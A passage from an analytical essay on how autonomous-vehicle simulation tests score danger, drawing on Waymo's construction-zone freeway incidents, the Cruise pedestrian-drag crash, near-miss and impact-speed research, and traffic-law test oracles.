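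Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed the software on 3,871 vehicles and began returning to freeways on 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted Waymo's freeway driving on 11 November, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that workers and equipment are present in such zones and that the incursions had continued despite the earlier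 fixes, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, according to Sataua's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026).

Waymo says the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions, so a collision oracle would have passed all three cars. A distance score could be misleading, because a car that moves into an empty closed lane to get away from another vehicle increases its smallest distance to other traffic. A search for small distances would therefore rank that test as safer than one in which the car stayed in its lane. The second cause listed in the recall report, too much priority for avoiding other hazards, suggests that some of the cars made a similar trade-off.

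This failure is much easier to score than the pull-over. A simulation includes the closure's location, so the fitness can be the car's distance from the closure's boundary, negative once the car is inside. Adding the car's speed inside the zone and its distance to any workers would distinguish a car that creeps a metre past a cone from one that drives through at 60 mph. But testers have to think of closures before the tests begin, because a general measure of closeness does not include them.

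### Do near misses predict crashes?

Most fitness functions for driving assume that a closer miss means more danger. Road safety researchers have studied a related question for decades, because crashes are too rare to show quickly how safe a junction or a driver is.

*Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) used data from a project that fitted 100 cars with cameras and sensors for about a year. The project recorded 69 crashes, many of them minor, and 761 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues found a strong relationship between how often the two occurred, and no evidence that they had different causes. However, estimates based on near-crashes tended to understate how much a factor such as distraction raised the risk of a crash.

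In *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, Gettman, Pu and colleagues (2008) used a method closer to search-based testing. They simulated traffic at 83 junctions with traffic lights in British Columbia, counted conflicts with a short time to collision, and compared these counts with real crash records. The conflict counts explained about 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, less than the 68% or so explained by a model based on traffic volume.

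Both studies support near misses as a rough sign of danger, but they compare drivers or places over many trips. A search ranks single runs and keeps the most extreme, which is harder. A junction with twice as many near misses probably has more crashes, but that doesn't mean a run with a time to collision of 0.4 s is more dangerous than one with 0.6 s. Crash counts also don't distinguish a crash that dents a bumper from one that kills someone.

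### Impact speed and injury

Once a car hits someone, speed is a much better guide to harm than distance. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, analysed pedestrians hit by the front of a car, van or light truck in the United States between 1994 and 1998. These are the estimated speeds at which the average risk reached each level:

| Risk | Severe injury | Death |
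|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 mph | 23 mph |
| 25% | 23 mph | 32 mph |
| 50% | 31 mph | 42 mph |
| 75% | 39 mph | 50 mph |
| 90% | 46 mph | 58 mph |

Age matters as well. A 70-year-old hit at 25 mph had about the same risk as a 30-year-old hit at 35 mph.

A tester could use these figures to turn impact speed into a score. At 18.6 mph, the Cruise car's speed at contact, the risk of severe injury is roughly 16%, interpolating between the first two rows. At 40 mph it would be over 75%, although the minimum distance is zero in both cases.

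But the Cruise crash also shows the limits of such a score. Tefft's figures are for ordinary collisions between a vehicle and a pedestrian, whereas another car had already hit this pedestrian at 21.7 mph, and she was lying on the road when a wheel ran over her. The figures also cover only the impact, so they give the same 16% risk whether the car then stays put or drags her 100 feet. The pull-over never exceeded 7.7 mph, which would count as very low risk in the table.

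### What Waymo's crash record can show

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reports that over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction Waymo puts at 82%. Together, these figures imply that Waymo's cars were in about 185 injury crashes and that human drivers would have been in just over 1,000.

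TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study also found fewer crashes, with 1.28 per million miles for the robotaxis over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

These figures count actual crashes, which is a major advantage over simulator scores. They are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers where they operate, though the size of the gap depends on how well the human comparison matches the same roads and conditions. They don't show whether Waymo's tests predicted crash rates. Checking that would require test scores recorded before release for several software versions, and each version's crash rate afterwards. A low crash rate could result from good test scores, from engineers who ignored the scores, or from careful limits on where the cars drive.

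An average over so many miles can also hide a serious fault. Suppose Waymo's cars had a fault that caused one extra injury crash every 10 million miles, the upper end of Cruise's estimate. The 27 extra crashes over 271 million miles would lower the reduction from 82% to about 79%. If the fault only made existing crashes worse, as the pull-over did, the number of injury crashes would not change. The injury crash count therefore has the same weakness as minimum distance, because neither changes after the first contact.

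Waymo also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Potter. That figure could change if a pull-over turned a minor injury into a serious one. But serious crashes are rarer, so detecting a difference takes many more miles. Neither figure includes cars that enter a closed lane without hitting anyone.

### Adding more oracles

One response is to check for more kinds of failure. *scenoRITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021), a method for testing Apollo, uses five oracles, which check for collisions, speeding, unsafe lane changes, hard braking and fast acceleration. Its genetic algorithm can change every property of the other road users, including their routes. It found 1,026 distinct violations, about 23% more than random generation and 24% more than an earlier method that could change only some of those properties.

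The wider set of five oracles finds problems that a collision oracle misses, but hard braking and fast acceleration are partly measures of comfort, so the total mixes crashes with rides that might make a passenger feel sick. In the Cruise crash, probably only two of the five would have registered a failure. The collision oracle would have recorded the first contact. The hard-braking oracle would have recorded the emergency stop, where deceleration peaked at 1.17 g, although braking hard was the right thing to do. The car never exceeded the speed limit, and it pulled over slowly enough to look like gentle driving.

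Traffic laws give testers a broader, ready-made list of things to check. *LawBreaker* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) translates Chinese traffic laws into formulas similar to signal temporal logic, then searches for different ways to break them. It found 14 kinds of violation in Apollo, and 173 of the test cases caused accidents. This kind of oracle would catch the car that ran a red light while staying in its lane.

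A fitness function that scores violations of traffic law might also have flagged the Cruise car's driving before anyone was hurt. California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Koopman argues that the car potentially broke this rule, because it more than doubled its speed in the 2.6 s that the pedestrian spent in its lane. It would have done the same if the Nissan had stopped in time, so a test without a collision could have exposed the problem. However, the law's wording is open to interpretation. Cruise's software had predicted that the pedestrian would be out of the way, and anyone writing the rule as a formula would have to decide whether that counts as due care.

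California also requires drivers involved in an injury crash to stop, and police cited the Nissan's driver, who fled, for breaking that law. A formula that encoded this law literally would pass the Cruise car, because it did stop for about a twentieth of a second. The formula needs to state how long the car must stay still and who may allow it to move again. But cars that stay still can block traffic. Cruise had been criticised for this, and Koopman suggests that the criticism may have influenced the decision to automate pulling over. An oracle that penalises stranded cars would favour the same design, unless another oracle checks for people under the car.

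Testers could use severity weights to choose between such conflicting oracles. The weights used to repair SafeDrive's rules depended only on distance for pedestrians. A better weight would combine the risk from impact speed with a large penalty for any movement of the car while it is touching a person. The penalty could not come from Tefft's figures, so engineers and trauma specialists would have to set it by judgement. Calò and colleagues also found that severity alone is a poor target for a search. For the Cruise crash, a more useful search would keep the first impact the same and look for subsequent actions by the car that make the injury worse.
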